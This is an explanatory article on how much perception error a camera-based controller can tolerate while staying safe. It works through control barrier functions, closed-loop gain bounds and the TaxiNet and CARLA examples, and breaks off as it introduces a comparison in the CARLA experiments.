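# How much perception error a controller can absorb and stay safe, and whether a network can be shown to stay within that limit

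## The control loop, the state estimate and the safe set

Many robots and vehicles steer by camera. In this arrangement, called perception-based control, a neural network turns each image into a few numbers, such as the vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane, and a conventional controller computes the steering from them. The numbers are never exactly right, so the controller acts on a slightly wrong estimate of where the vehicle is. Control theory offers ways to calculate how large the error can get before the vehicle leaves the states its designers count as safe. One can then try to prove that the network's error stays within that limit.

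A proof about a neural network needs a specification. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) formulates verification as deciding whether every input that meets a condition P gives an output that meets a condition Q. "The image is read correctly" supplies neither condition. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a street, and according to *CAMUS* (2019), a paper on specifying perception systems through simulators, formally stating where the pedestrians are in a given image would already require a faultless solution to the perception task. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) proposed specifying the whole system instead. The requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to write down and does not mention a network. Deriving a numerical requirement for the network from it takes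 a model of the machine and of how an error travels through it.

### The loop

Boeing has developed an experimental system, TaxiNet, that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway by camera, and several research groups have taken it as a test case. The thing that moves, here the aircraft, is the plant. Its state x consists of the quantities that describe it for the purpose at hand. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, use two: the distance in metres from the centreline and the heading error, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the line. A camera, the sensor, takes a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels. A network of 24 layers maps the picture to two numbers, the state estimate x̂. The controller computes a steering command from x̂, the input u. That input and the present state together determine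 the next state, from which the camera takes the next picture:

state x → image → estimate x̂ → input u → next state x

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) models a Cessna 208B taxiing at v = 5 m/s in a flight simulator. In each time step Δt, the sideways position p changes by vΔt sin θ, where θ is the heading error, and θ changes by (v/L)Δt tan φ, where L is a fixed length of the aircraft and φ is the steering angle. The controller sets φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, using only the network's estimates of p and θ. If the position estimate is off by one metre, the command shifts by 0.74, so the aircraft begins to correct an offset that does not exist and the next image is taken from a slightly wrong position.

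The perception error is e = x̂ − x, and ε is an upper bound on its size. On 11,108 test images, Păsăreanu and colleagues measured a mean absolute error of 1.185 for the position and 7.86 for the heading. Individual errors can be much larger, and they depend on the state. When the same group sorted the headings into three classes, the network gave the right class for 96% of the images in one class and 52% in another.

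The error also depends on more than the state, since light and weather change the image even when the aircraft is in the same place. The failures in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) include a stretch of simulated runway where the network confused a painted marking with the centreline. Much of the theory simplifies the relation between state and measurement. For example, *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each state produces exactly one measurement, and that the measurement in principle determines the state.

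### Safe sets and forward invariance

The safe set is the set of states that the system must never leave. It is usually defined by a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside, so the safe set is all x with h(x) ≥ 0. Păsăreanu and colleagues use two requirements from their industrial partner: the aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and never turn more than 35° from it. The first becomes h(x) = 64 − p², where p is the distance from the centreline in metres. The designer chooses the safe set, and *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports a much stricter requirement from Boeing for the same system, which is to track the centreline to within 1.5 m.

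These limits apply to the aircraft's true state, not to the perception error. Comparing the mean error of 1.185 m with the 8 m limit therefore doesn't show that the aircraft is safe, because safety depends on where the aircraft ends up after the controller has acted on a long run of wrong readings.

Safety in this literature means forward invariance, which requires that a system starting in the set stays in it for all later time. Some sets that seem reasonable are not forward invariant under any controller. An aircraft 7.9 m from the centreline with a heading of 30° outwards satisfies both requirements, but it moves sideways at 2.5 m/s and will cross the line in 0.04 seconds, too soon for any controller to turn it back. Designers therefore look for a smaller set inside the original one, called a control invariant set, that some controller can keep the system in.

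### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h whose value the controller can always keep from falling too fast. Deep inside the safe set h may fall quickly, but the allowed rate shrinks to zero at the edge. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) describes this condition as one that "requires a system to slow down" as it nears the boundary.

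The inequality is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = ch with a positive constant c. In that case h can shrink no faster than an exponential decay, which comes ever closer to zero and never reaches it.

Most of the theory deals with systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, in which f describes how the state moves when the input is zero and g how the input acts on it. By the chain rule, the rate of change of h then splits into two parts:

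dh/dt = Lf h(x) + Lg h(x)·u.

The drift term Lf h is the slope of h times f, the rate at which h would change with no input. The input term Lg h is the slope of h times g, which measures how strongly the input can change h. Both are Lie derivatives, or rates of change of a function along a given direction of motion. The function h is a CBF if at every state in the safe set some u satisfies the inequality strictly. If the input is unlimited, such a u always exists where Lg h is not zero. Where Lg h is zero, the input cannot affect h, so the drift term must satisfy the inequality by itself. Any controller that obeys the inequality throughout the safe set, and does not react infinitely sharply to small changes of state, makes the set forward invariant.

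For the taxiing aircraft, h = 64 − p² is not a CBF, because steering affects position only through the heading, so Lg h is zero everywhere. The usual remedy is to include the motion towards the edge in h. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, keep a simulated wheeled robot in the corridor |z| ≤ 1 with h = 1 − z² − zv sin θ, which is the plain corridor function plus half its own rate of change. This h is already low well before a robot heading for the wall reaches it.

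### The safety filter

Engineers usually start with a nominal controller, which performs the task but may be unsafe, and add a safety filter based on the barrier. At each instant the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the input u closest to the nominal input that satisfies Lf h(x) + Lg h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)). If the nominal input already satisfies the inequality, it passes through unchanged. The problem is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear, and with a single constraint the solution is an explicit formula. Ames and colleagues developed the approach with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016). Onboard computers can solve such problems fast enough for real machines. Cosner and colleagues, for example, ran a more elaborate version 250 times a second on a Segway, the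 two-wheeled self-balancing vehicle.

All of this assumes that the filter has the true state x. In a perception-based system it has only the estimate x̂, so it evaluates Lf h, Lg h and α(h) at the wrong point. The Lipschitz constant of each function bounds the resulting error. For a function F on a given set, it is the smallest L such that |F(a) − F(b)| ≤ L|a − b| for all a and b in the set, which is the steepest slope of F there. An estimate within ε of the true state therefore gives a value of F within Lε of the true value. Measurement-robust control barrier functions tighten the barrier inequality by terms of this kind.

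A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the set. For x², it is 2 between −1 and 1, but no finite constant exists on the whole line. The constant is also hard to compute for complicated machines. Dean and colleagues estimated the constants for their simulated Segway from the steepest slope between neighbouring grid points. This estimate can be too low, because the function may be steeper between those points.

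### A running example

The smallest system that shows the whole problem is dx/dt = x + u, which has one state and one input and is safe while |x| ≤ 1. The controller receives x̂ = x + e with |e| ≤ ε, and u is unbounded. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) uses the same system, with h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h.

| Quantity | Running example | Lipschitz constant for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
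|---|---|---|
| α(h(x)) | 1 − x² | 2 |
| Drift term Lf h | −2x² | 4 |
| Input term Lg h | −2x | 2 |

Without control (u = 0), the state grows exponentially as x(t) = x(0)eᵗ unless it starts at exactly zero. It reaches the edge of the safe set after 0.69 time units if it starts at 0.5, and after 4.6 if it starts at 0.01.

We now add a safety filter whose nominal input is zero. The barrier inequality is −2x² − 2xu ≥ −(1 − x²), which for positive x means u ≤ (1 − 3x²)/(2x). Up to x = 0.577, zero input satisfies this, so the filter does nothing. Beyond that point, the filter applies u = (1 − 3x²)/(2x), which pushes x to the left and reaches −1 at x = 1, where it exactly cancels the drift. If the filter uses the true state, dh/dt then equals −h, and x approaches 1 without reaching it.

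Suppose instead that the estimate always reads 0.1 too low, and that the filter uses x̂ as if it were x. When the true state reaches 1, the estimate is 0.9 and the filter computes u = (1 − 2.43)/1.8 = −0.79. The drift is +1, so x moves outwards at a speed of 0.21. A system that starts at 0.5 leaves the safe set after about 1.17 time units, when the estimate still gives h = 0.19, and comes to rest at 1.205. With a constant error ε, the state settles at 2ε + √(1 + ε²), roughly 1 + 2ε for small errors, so in this set-up any constant error in the wrong direction breaks the guarantee. This depends partly on the nominal input. If that were u = −2x̂, the inequality would hold at every estimate and the filter would never have to act.

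Larger systems fail in the same way. Dean and colleagues subtracted 0.2 from the pitch angle given to their simulated Segway's filter, and the true state left the safe set. It also left when the estimate came from a regression model trained on 800 camera images, with errors of at most 0.183. In corridor simulations by Nanayakkara and colleagues, an ordinary CBF filter violated safety at errors as small as 0.1. In the pitch-offset and corridor tests, the researchers chose the direction of the error to cause harm, so the results show that such failures can happen but give little indication of how often.

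Cosner and colleagues also ran a hardware test, driving a Segway at 1 m/s towards a limit at 2 m and using a commercial tracking camera to estimate its position. The estimate stayed within the limit throughout, but the Segway crossed it after 6.7 seconds. This was a single run, but nobody had tampered with the camera's readings.

A more cautious filter can fix the running example only while ε is moderate. If the estimate is exactly zero, the true state may be anywhere from −ε to ε. Once ε is so large that a state at +ε needs a push to the left, a state at −ε needs an equal push to the right, and no single input provides both. Nanayakkara and colleagues plot the inputs that are safe for every state compatible with a given estimate. For large errors, no such input exists when the estimate is near the origin, whatever search method the designer uses.

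## What it means for a controller to tolerate a perception error

The safety filter in the running example tolerates no error, however small, but the controller u = −2x̂ keeps the same system safe under every error up to 0.5. At the right-hand edge, x = 1, the drift moves the state outwards at speed 1 and the controller pushes it back at speed 2x̂. The state cannot cross the edge as long as the reading there is at least 0.5, which an error of at most 0.5 guarantees. By symmetry, the same argument works at the left-hand edge.

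### Tolerable, observed and certified error

For a given plant, safe set and controller, the tolerable error is the largest ε for which a system that starts anywhere in the safe set never leaves it, provided the size of the perception error never exceeds ε. Within that limit the error may be constant, change abruptly or always point in the most harmful direction. For the controller u = −Kx̂ with a gain K above 1, the calculation above gives a tolerable error of 1 − 1/K, which is 0.75 for K = 4 and 0.9 for K = 10.

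Such exact answers are rare. Most methods prove the statement only up to some ε, so in practice the tolerable error is the largest one for which a particular safety argument holds. The machine may stay safe under larger errors.

This definition does not involve the network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses this to derive, without analysing the network itself, conditions on the network's outputs that keep the TaxiNet aircraft safe.

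Two other quantities describe the network. The observed error is what engineers measure on test images. The certified error is a proven upper bound on the error for every input in a defined set. If the test images belong to that set, the network's worst error on the set lies between the largest observed error and the certified error. A certified error below the tolerable error proves that the network stays within the limit on that set. An observed error below the tolerable error does not rule out errors above the limit on untested images, but an observed error above it shows that the safety argument does not apply.

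Dean and colleagues simulated a Segway whose robust filter assumed errors of at most 0.2, but the largest error during the camera-driven run was 0.201. The Segway stayed safe, as expected with an excess of only 0.001. Strictly speaking, though, the theorem did not cover that run, and no one had certified the camera model.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) compared tolerable and observed error in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They ran a taxiing network on simulated runway images and recorded its errors in position and heading. They then set limits on both errors that covered a chosen share of the recorded ones, and computed whether errors within those limits could drive the aircraft 10 m off the centreline within 20 seconds. An aircraft starting on the centreline was safe when the limits covered up to 99.68% of the recorded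 errors. Roughly three in a thousand recorded errors were therefore larger than the controller could be shown to absorb.

### Who chooses first

How much error is tolerable depends on whether the controller or the error bound is chosen first. Lin and colleagues started with a fixed controller and asked how much error it could tolerate. When they raised the share to 0.997, that controller became unsafe, but other settings of its two gains remained safe. The limit they had found therefore applied to one pair of gains, and choosing another pair could change it.

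A designer who knows ε in advance can choose the controller to suit it. In the running example, K = 1/(1 − ε) is enough for any ε below 1. At ε = 1, the reading x̂ = 0 could come from either edge of the safe set, and the state stays inside only if u ≤ −1 at x = 1 and u ≥ 1 at x = −1. A memoryless controller, which computes its input from the present reading alone, cannot do both, so no such controller can keep the state safe when the error bound is 1 or more.

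Remembering past readings does not help here either, unless the controller knows the starting state exactly. Suppose two possible starting states are a small distance apart and the sensor always reads 0, which is within the error bound for every state in the safe set. The controller receives the same readings and applies the same inputs from both, while the gap between the two states grows exponentially. Once the gap exceeds 2, at least one state has left the safe set, which is only 2 wide.

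Dean and colleagues state the general form of this test for barrier functions. For each reading, there must be a single input that satisfies the barrier inequality at every state that could have produced the reading. *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions* (2022) likewise looks for one input that is safe for every state in a set known to contain the true state. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) instead uses the error bound to construct a set such that the true state is safe whenever the estimate lies in that set.

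In the definition, "for every error" has to come after the choice of controller. Otherwise, the controller could learn the error, subtract it, and then choose its input, so every error would be tolerable.

Designers often don't know ε when they design the controller. Nanayakkara and colleagues build a margin into the barrier inequality without using an error bound, then calculate two error thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the original safe set stays forward invariant. Between the two, the state may leave that set but remains in a somewhat larger one. Similarly, with errors of up to 0.6, the controller u = −2x̂ no longer guarantees |x| ≤ 1, but it does guarantee |x| ≤ 1.2.

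A very large gain can be unsafe, even for a designer who has no bound on the perception error. The tolerable error 1 − 1/K grows with the gain K, but this formula assumes that the controller reacts continuously. If the camera instead delivers a picture every 0.25 time units and the input stays constant in between, then with K = 10 and a perfect reading at x = 1, the state overshoots to −1.56 by the next picture. With K = 2, the tolerable error is still 0.5. Nanayakkara and colleagues describe a related effect in their method, where an excessive margin makes the controller so sensitive to small changes of state that both thresholds shrink. In the taxiing study, a high gain on the position error made the aircraft overcorrect and leave the runway.

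For some systems, no feedback law is robust to even small measurement errors. *Stability and stabilization*, a survey of how to steer systems to rest, discusses systems that need a discontinuous controller, one that switches abruptly between, say, left and right. Near the switching point, a tiny measurement error can put the reading on the wrong side, so the controller repeatedly commands the wrong direction. A controller with some memory can still steer such a system to rest, as can one that waits a minimum time between measurements.

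### The forms a bound can take

The simplest bound is one number for all states. If the state has several components, this number must account for their combined error, because an estimate that is off by up to 0.3 m sideways and 0.4 m along the road can be off by 0.5 m in total. Each component can also have its own limit. *GUARDIAN* (2026), a paper on safety filters for perception systems under attack, assumes such limits and leaves determining and verifying them to a calibration stage after training.

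A single error limit for all states must be small enough for the most sensitive one, so it is stricter than necessary everywhere else. Dean and colleagues derive a limit that varies with the state. It is larger where the input has a strong effect on h, or where the drift alone satisfies the barrier inequality by a wide margin. They use it to decide where to collect training images, since the network needs denser data where the limit is tight. A bound can also depend on time. Lin and colleagues model a lunar rover that drives with its headlights off, and let the bound on its position error grow by 0.1 m along each axis for every second since the lights were last on.

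Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, limit how fast the error grows away from the training data. Suppose the error changes by at most S per unit of distance within some radius of a training point. The error at a new state within that radius is then at most the error at the training point plus S times the distance between them. If the network is wrong by 0.1 at a training point and S is 0.5, a state 0.4 away has an error of at most 0.3. S depends on the network and on how the scene turns into an image, so they estimate it by sampling densely around each training point and adding a margin to the steepest slope they find. The margin relies on a further assumption about how smooth the error is.

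The most flexible way to state the tolerance is as a set of allowed perception outputs for each state. In the running example with u = −2x̂, a reading that is much too high at x = 1 is harmless because it only makes the controller push back harder. If the error depends smoothly on the state, the safety argument only requires the reading to be at least 0.5 at x = 1 and at most −0.5 at x = −1, which a symmetric bound on |e| cannot express.

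A perception contract is a rule of this type. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map M that assigns a set of readings to each state x and meets two conditions. Correctness requires that the controller keep the system in its invariant set whenever the reading lies in M(x). Conformance requires that the real perception system always produce a reading in M(x). A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to meet but correctness harder. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) contrasts contracts with weakest assumptions, which are the loosest conditions under which the system remains safe and do not take the actual perception component into account.

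Requirements on perception can concern recognition rates instead of errors in distance. *Pacti* (2023), a software tool for combining contracts between components, takes a safety contract for a whole vehicle and a contract for its controller, and computes what the object detector must still guarantee. In its pedestrian example, the detector's model gives the rate at which it recognises an object at a given distance, and the controller's model converts these rates into the probability that the car behaves safely.

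### Why the average error is not enough

A network's average error, the figure usually reported in machine learning, can be well below the tolerable limit while the system is still unsafe. Suppose a network for the running example is wrong by 0.05 on 99% of images and by 0.9 on the other 1%. Its mean error is about 0.06, far below the tolerable 0.5. If the images with large errors are scattered, they may do no harm, because the controller can use the next image to correct the state before it has moved far. But if they all show the same spot, say a patch of glare near x = 1 that makes the network estimate x as 0.1, the controller pushes back with only 0.2 against a drift of 1, and the state leaves the safe set every time it reaches that spot.

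A mean error also depends on how often each state occurs in the test set, which can differ from how often it occurs in the closed loop. Dean, Matni and colleagues point out that if engineers collect data with one controller and use them to build another, the new controller will lead to different images. They add that control needs worst-case bounds, which standard statistical tools handle poorly. Resampling the test data, a common way to gauge the uncertainty of an estimate, typically gives no consistent estimate of a maximum. Even estimating the average over the worst cases takes billions of samples to guarantee 99.999% reliability.

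Averages do support another type of guarantee. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models perception errors statistically and gives a condition for mean-square stability and an upper bound on the steady-state error. Such a result limits how far the vehicle strays on average. If the mean squared deviation in the running example were 0.04, the state could still be at or beyond the edge up to 4% of the time. That may be acceptable for passenger comfort, but it does not satisfy forward invariance.

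### From system safety to a requirement on the network

With the tolerable error in hand, the argument that a system with learned perception is safe has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model of the plant's motion is right.
2. Under that model, the controller keeps the system in the safe set for every perception error within the bound.
3. The network's error is within the bound in every state the system reaches.
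4. Therefore, a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who doubts it must doubt either a premise or the choice of safe set.

The model can be wrong because the road is slippery, the load is heavier than expected or the steering responds late. Such faults reduce the perception error the controller can tolerate. If the drift in the running example is really 1.2x, the controller u = −2x̂ can absorb only 0.4, so a network certified to 0.45 is no longer enough. *GUARDIAN* includes a bounded disturbance in its model to cover external forces, worn actuators and modelling error. This weakens the first premise to a claim that the disturbance stays within its bound.

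The premise about the controller is a mathematical claim, which fails if the proof does not fit the controller that actually runs. For example, a filter may be proved safe for the true state but run on the estimate, which *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes as unsound. Dean and colleagues note that engineers also often add a slack term, which lets the filter violate the inequality by some amount so that its optimisation problem always has a solution. The relaxed filter may no longer enforce safety.

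Testing cannot replace the proof, because the premise covers every error signal within the bound. Lin and colleagues simulated the rover 10,000 times with random errors from each starting state in a grid. From many of those states, none of the random runs ended in a collision, but the worst-case errors do cause one.

The third premise depends on both the network and its surroundings, so new surroundings can break it even if the network stays the same. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) notes that measurement-robust barrier functions cover static, bounded errors, and addresses readings unlike the training data. Miao and colleagues state their contracts for a given range of conditions, such as light and weather, and rely on experts to name the factors that matter, so the guarantee doesn't cover fog if nobody listed it. Even within that range, they check conformance only against data. *Verifying Controllers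 with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) explains that conformance has to be evaluated empirically because nobody fully understands how the perception system depends on its environment.

The error bound is usually required to hold in every state of the safe set. Requiring it in "every state the system reaches" looks circular, because which states the system reaches depends on whether it is safe. The requirement on the safe set avoids this. Suppose the system left the set at some moment. It was inside until then, so the error was within the bound, and by the second premise the system could not have left.

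This works only if the network is accurate throughout the safe set. Many networks are accurate only near their training data, and then one must also show that the controller keeps the system near those data. Dean, Matni and colleagues do this for linear systems by limiting how strongly the control loop amplifies measurement error.

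## Bounds from how strongly a linear control loop amplifies measurement error

In the running example dx/dt = x + u, the controller u = −Kx̂ keeps the state within |x| ≤ 1 for every error up to 1 − 1/K. That bound came from checking the edge of the safe set. Control engineers usually derive it by calculating how far an error of a given size can push the state and comparing that distance with the room available. This method also works for systems with many state components.

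### The closed-loop gain

Putting x̂ = x + e into the controller gives dx/dt = −(K − 1)x − Ke. The first term pulls the state towards zero and the second can push it away. A constant error e holds the state at a distance K|e|/(K − 1) from zero, where the two terms cancel. If the error varies but its magnitude never exceeds |e|, a state that starts at zero stays within that distance, because there the first term is at least as large as the second.

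The factor K/(K − 1) is the closed-loop gain G from measurement error to state, which is the largest deviation of the state divided by the largest error that causes it. The state stays within 1 as long as Gε ≤ 1, so the tolerable error is 1/G. For K = 2, G is 2 and the tolerable error is 0.5. For K = 4, they are 4/3 and 0.75. G is different from K, which measures how strongly the controller reacts to a reading. Here a larger K makes G smaller, but G always stays above 1.

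A real controller receives one picture at a time. Suppose a picture arrives every 0.25 time units, the input stays constant between pictures, and K = 2. An error of 1 in a single picture displaces the state by 0.57 when the next picture arrives. This displacement shrinks to 0.41 one picture later, then to 0.29, and so on. The displacements caused by errors in successive pictures add up, and the worst case is when they all have the same sign. The closed-loop gain is therefore the sum of the sizes of the displacements from a single error of 1, which is again 2.

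With K = 5 each correction overshoots, so the displacements alternate in sign. The worst-case error also alternates, and G is 1.64. The smallest G for any K with this camera is 1.28, at K = 4.5, so no controller of this form can tolerate an error above 0.78.

When a state has several components, engineers add up the sizes of each component's displacements over time and across all measured quantities. The largest of these totals is the L1 norm of the loop's response.

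Other disturbances reduce the perception error the controller can tolerate. If a gust can add up to 0.1 to dx/dt and K = 4, it moves the state by at most 0.1/(K − 1) = 0.033. The tolerable error then drops from 0.75 to (1 − 0.033)/G = 0.725.

### Errors that grow away from the training data

This calculation needs one error bound for the whole safe set, and a network that is accurate only near its training data may not have a useful one. Dean, Matni and colleagues therefore let the error depend on the machine's state. They consider a linear plant, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Hw(t), with known matrices A, B and H and a disturbance w. An unknown function turns each state into an image, and a learned map turns the image into a reading y = Cx + e, where e is the error. The matrix C selects the part of the state that the map reads, such as position but not speed.

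The camera and the learned map together act as a noisy position sensor for the controller. Unlike ordinary sensor noise, their error depends on the machine's state. The state in turn depends on earlier errors, so a bad reading can move the machine to a place where the next reading is worse.

Two inequalities describe this loop. Let D be the largest distance between the machine and the nearest training point during a run, and let E be the largest perception error.

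The first inequality is the slope bound from the previous section, with R0 for the largest error at the training points and r for the radius within which the slope S holds:

E ≤ R0 + S·D, as long as D ≤ r.

The paper calls this "closeness implies generalization". Its "safe set" is the region where the bound on the error stays below a chosen level, so the term describes where the readings are good rather than where the machine must stay.

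The other inequality comes from the control loop. Even with perfect readings the machine would not stay exactly on its training points, because disturbances push it and its task may lead elsewhere. Call this nominal deviation d. Perception errors add at most G times their size, so

D ≤ d + G·E.

This is "generalization implies closeness". Good readings keep the machine near the data, and nearness to the data keeps the readings good.

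Substituting the first inequality into the second gives D ≤ (d + G·R0)/(1 − S·G), provided that S·G is below 1. The result is useful only if it does not exceed r, because the slope bound says nothing beyond that radius. Rearranging D ≤ r gives the condition of the main theorem:

G ≤ (1 − d/r)/(S + R0/r).

In the running example, K = 4 gives G = 4/3. If d = 0.2, r = 1 and R0 = 0.1, the condition becomes 4/3 ≤ 0.8/(S + 0.1), which holds for slopes S up to 0.5.

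At that slope, the nominal deviation of 0.2 allows an error of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. That error allows a deviation of 0.2 + 4/3 × 0.2 = 0.47. A deviation of 0.47 allows an error of 0.33, which in turn allows a deviation of 0.64. Because S·G = 2/3, each round adds two thirds of what the previous round added, so the deviation approaches 1 and the error approaches 0.6. If S·G were 1 or more, the additions would never shrink and the method would give no bound.

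As with the safe set earlier, the reasoning is not circular, because an error in one picture affects the state only from the next time step on. If every state so far was within 1 of the training data, every error so far was at most 0.6, so the next state is at most 0.2 + 4/3 × 0.6 = 1 away from the data.

The figure of 0.6 is consistent with the earlier tolerance of 0.75 for K = 4. The nominal deviation uses 0.2 of the available distance of 1, and an error of 0.6 uses the remaining 0.8.

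How steep a slope the loop can absorb depends on the controller. With d, r and R0 as above:

| Controller gain K | Closed-loop gain G | Tolerable error if d = 0 | Largest slope S if d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.9 | 0.62 |

The last row requires a controller that reacts almost continuously.

### A slip in the printed error bound

Putting the bound on D back into E ≤ R0 + S·D gives the largest possible perception error:

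E ≤ (S·d + R0)/(1 − S·G).

In the example this is (0.1 + 0.1)/(1/3) = 0.6. The December 2019 text has d + R0 in the numerator instead of S·d + R0, and would give 0.9. The numerator is also d + R0 on the conference poster and in Dean (2021), *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems*, a doctoral thesis based partly on this work. The paper's proof leads to S·d, because its last step substitutes the bound on the deviation into an inequality that multiplies the deviation by S.

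When S is below 1, the printed bound is valid but too cautious. This is always the case in the running example, where G exceeds 1 and S·G must stay below 1. A plant that is stable by itself can have a gain small enough to allow S above 1, and then the printed bound is too small. With G = 0.35, S = 2, d = 0.2, R0 = 0.1 and r = 1, the condition on the gain holds and the printed formula gives 1, but the error can reach 1.67. This happens, for example, in the system x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) + 0.154, where u is −0.269 times the reading and the reading is too low by 0.1 + 2x for positive x. The system settles at x = 0.78, where the error is 1.67. The mistake in the formula does not affect the condition on the gain or the conclusion that the machine stays within r of its data.

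### Estimating the slope

The condition is only as trustworthy as S. Dean, Matni and colleagues prove how large a margin they must add to the steepest slope they find by sampling, Ŝ:

S ≤ Ŝ(1 + δ/τ) + L·δ/τ,

where δ is the greatest distance from any state in the region to the nearest sample, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the error there. The number τ expresses a further assumption, that the steepest slope occurs at least a distance τ from the training point. Without it, a tiny spike right next to the training point could go unnoticed.

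Suppose the steepest observed slope is 0.4, L is 1 and τ is 0.2. With δ = 0.02 the formula gives S ≤ 0.54, which is too large for the controller with K = 4. With δ = 0.01 it gives S ≤ 0.47, which is small enough. However, a finer grid needs more samples. Covering a radius r around each training point takes (r/δ)ⁿ samples, where n is the number of state components. For r = 1 and δ = 0.01, that is 100 samples for one component, 10,000 for two, and 100 million for the four components of position and speed in two directions.

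The weak point of this estimate is that it relies on L, which the samples cannot confirm. S cannot exceed L, so an engineer who knew that L was at most 0.5 would not need to sample. Sampling helps only when the known L is too large to be useful by itself. Dean concludes in the thesis that such smoothness assumptions are no more natural than assuming S outright, and so drops the estimation step and treats S as a given property of the problem.

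*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022) does not require a slope bound. It treats the camera and network as a black box that may be discontinuous and may give the same reading for different states. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a probability distribution for an unknown value, to pairs of true states and readings. For each reading, the model gives a set that contains the true state with high probability, and the controller must be safe for every state in that set. In place of a slope bound, the method assumes that the error behaves like a sample from the chosen Gaussian process, whose settings include how quickly the error tends to vary. The search for a controller can fail if widely different states produce the same reading, in which case the algorithm lists the readings responsible.

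### Choosing a controller with a small enough gain

In the running example, one can adjust K by hand until G is small enough. For a machine with several components, a controller that remembers past readings may have hundreds of coefficients, and the closed-loop gain depends on them in a complicated way. Dean, Matni and colleagues turn the choice of coefficients into a tractable optimisation problem using system level synthesis, a method that Yuh-Shyang Wang, Nikolai Matni and John Doyle developed.

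System level synthesis optimises the behaviour of the loop first and works out the controller afterwards. For a linear plant with a linear controller, the state and the input at any moment are sums of the effects of all earlier disturbances and measurement errors. The displacements 0.57, 0.41 and 0.29 above are examples of these effects. The method treats the numbers that describe the effects, called the system responses, as the unknowns. They must satisfy linear equations that follow from A, B and C. Any responses that satisfy these equations correspond to an actual controller, which can be recovered with a formula.

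The closed-loop gain is a sum of absolute values of these unknowns, so an upper limit on it is a convex constraint. Solvers can reliably find the best solution of a convex problem. The same limit need not be convex when written in terms of the controller's coefficients.

Dean, Matni and colleagues apply this to following a series of waypoints. The nominal deviation d then has two parts. One is the distance between the waypoints and the training data, at most ρ. The other is the lag behind the waypoints, which is at most the largest jump between successive waypoints, Δ, times a second gain Gw. The condition becomes

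(S + R0/r)·G + (Δ/r)·Gw + ρ/r ≤ 1.

With S = 0.5, R0 = 0.1, r = 1 and G = 4/3, the first term is 0.8. Waypoint jumps of 0.05 with Gw = 2 add 0.1, and waypoints within 0.1 of the data add another 0.1. The total is 1, so the condition just holds.

A designer wants both gains to be small, but the linear equations link them. A controller that follows its waypoints closely has to react to its readings, and therefore to the errors in them. A more accurate network or wider training data allows a more ambitious task. If the task is too demanding, no responses satisfy the constraints, and the designer learns this before building anything.

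The exact problem has infinitely many unknowns because an error can affect the system forever. For their experiments, the researchers made the problem finite by requiring all responses to vanish after 200 time steps.

### When the condition cannot be relaxed

Arguments of this type are often too cautious, because they multiply worst cases that may never occur together. Dean, Matni and colleagues show that the caution is unavoidable for loops in which a constant measurement error is the most harmful kind. They consider steering to the origin with a network that makes no error there, so d and R0 are zero and the condition reduces to S·G < 1.

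The running example is one such case and shows why. Suppose the network underestimates the distance by a fixed fraction S, so e = −Sx. The controller then receives (1 − S)x, and dx/dt = x − K(1 − S)x. The state returns to zero only if K(1 − S) > 1, which means S < 1 − 1/K, or equivalently S·G < 1. For K = 4 and S = 0.75, the reading is a quarter of the true value and the input exactly cancels the drift, so the state stays where it is. At any larger S, the state moves away from zero. A controller with K = 4 therefore cannot be safe for every error function of slope 0.75.

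The paper's example is the double integrator, a vehicle whose input changes its speed and whose speed changes its position. The network estimates both speed and position, and the controller is the standard one that minimises average squared deviation and effort. The harmful error function makes both estimates too low by position/G. A vehicle standing still at position 1 then appears closer to the origin than it is and seems to be moving towards it. The controller therefore applies no input, so the vehicle never returns and the origin is not a stable resting point.

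The proof of necessity constructs an error function that makes the controller fail, but a particular network may have a different error function. In the running example, readings that are too high in proportion to the distance, e = +Sx, are harmless for any S if they arrive continuously. So no test based on S alone could accept more loops of this class, but a test that used the direction of the error could.

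### Simulated driving

Dean, Matni and colleagues tested the method on synthetic 64 by 64 pixel images of a blurry white circle on a black background, and on 800 by 600 pixel dashboard views from CARLA, a driving simulator. In both tests, the moving object had to follow a repeating path and was a double integrator in each of two directions, with a time step of 0.1. They generated the training runs with a controller that had access to the true state.

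For the synthetic images a linear map was enough. For CARLA they compared two ways of reading the position:

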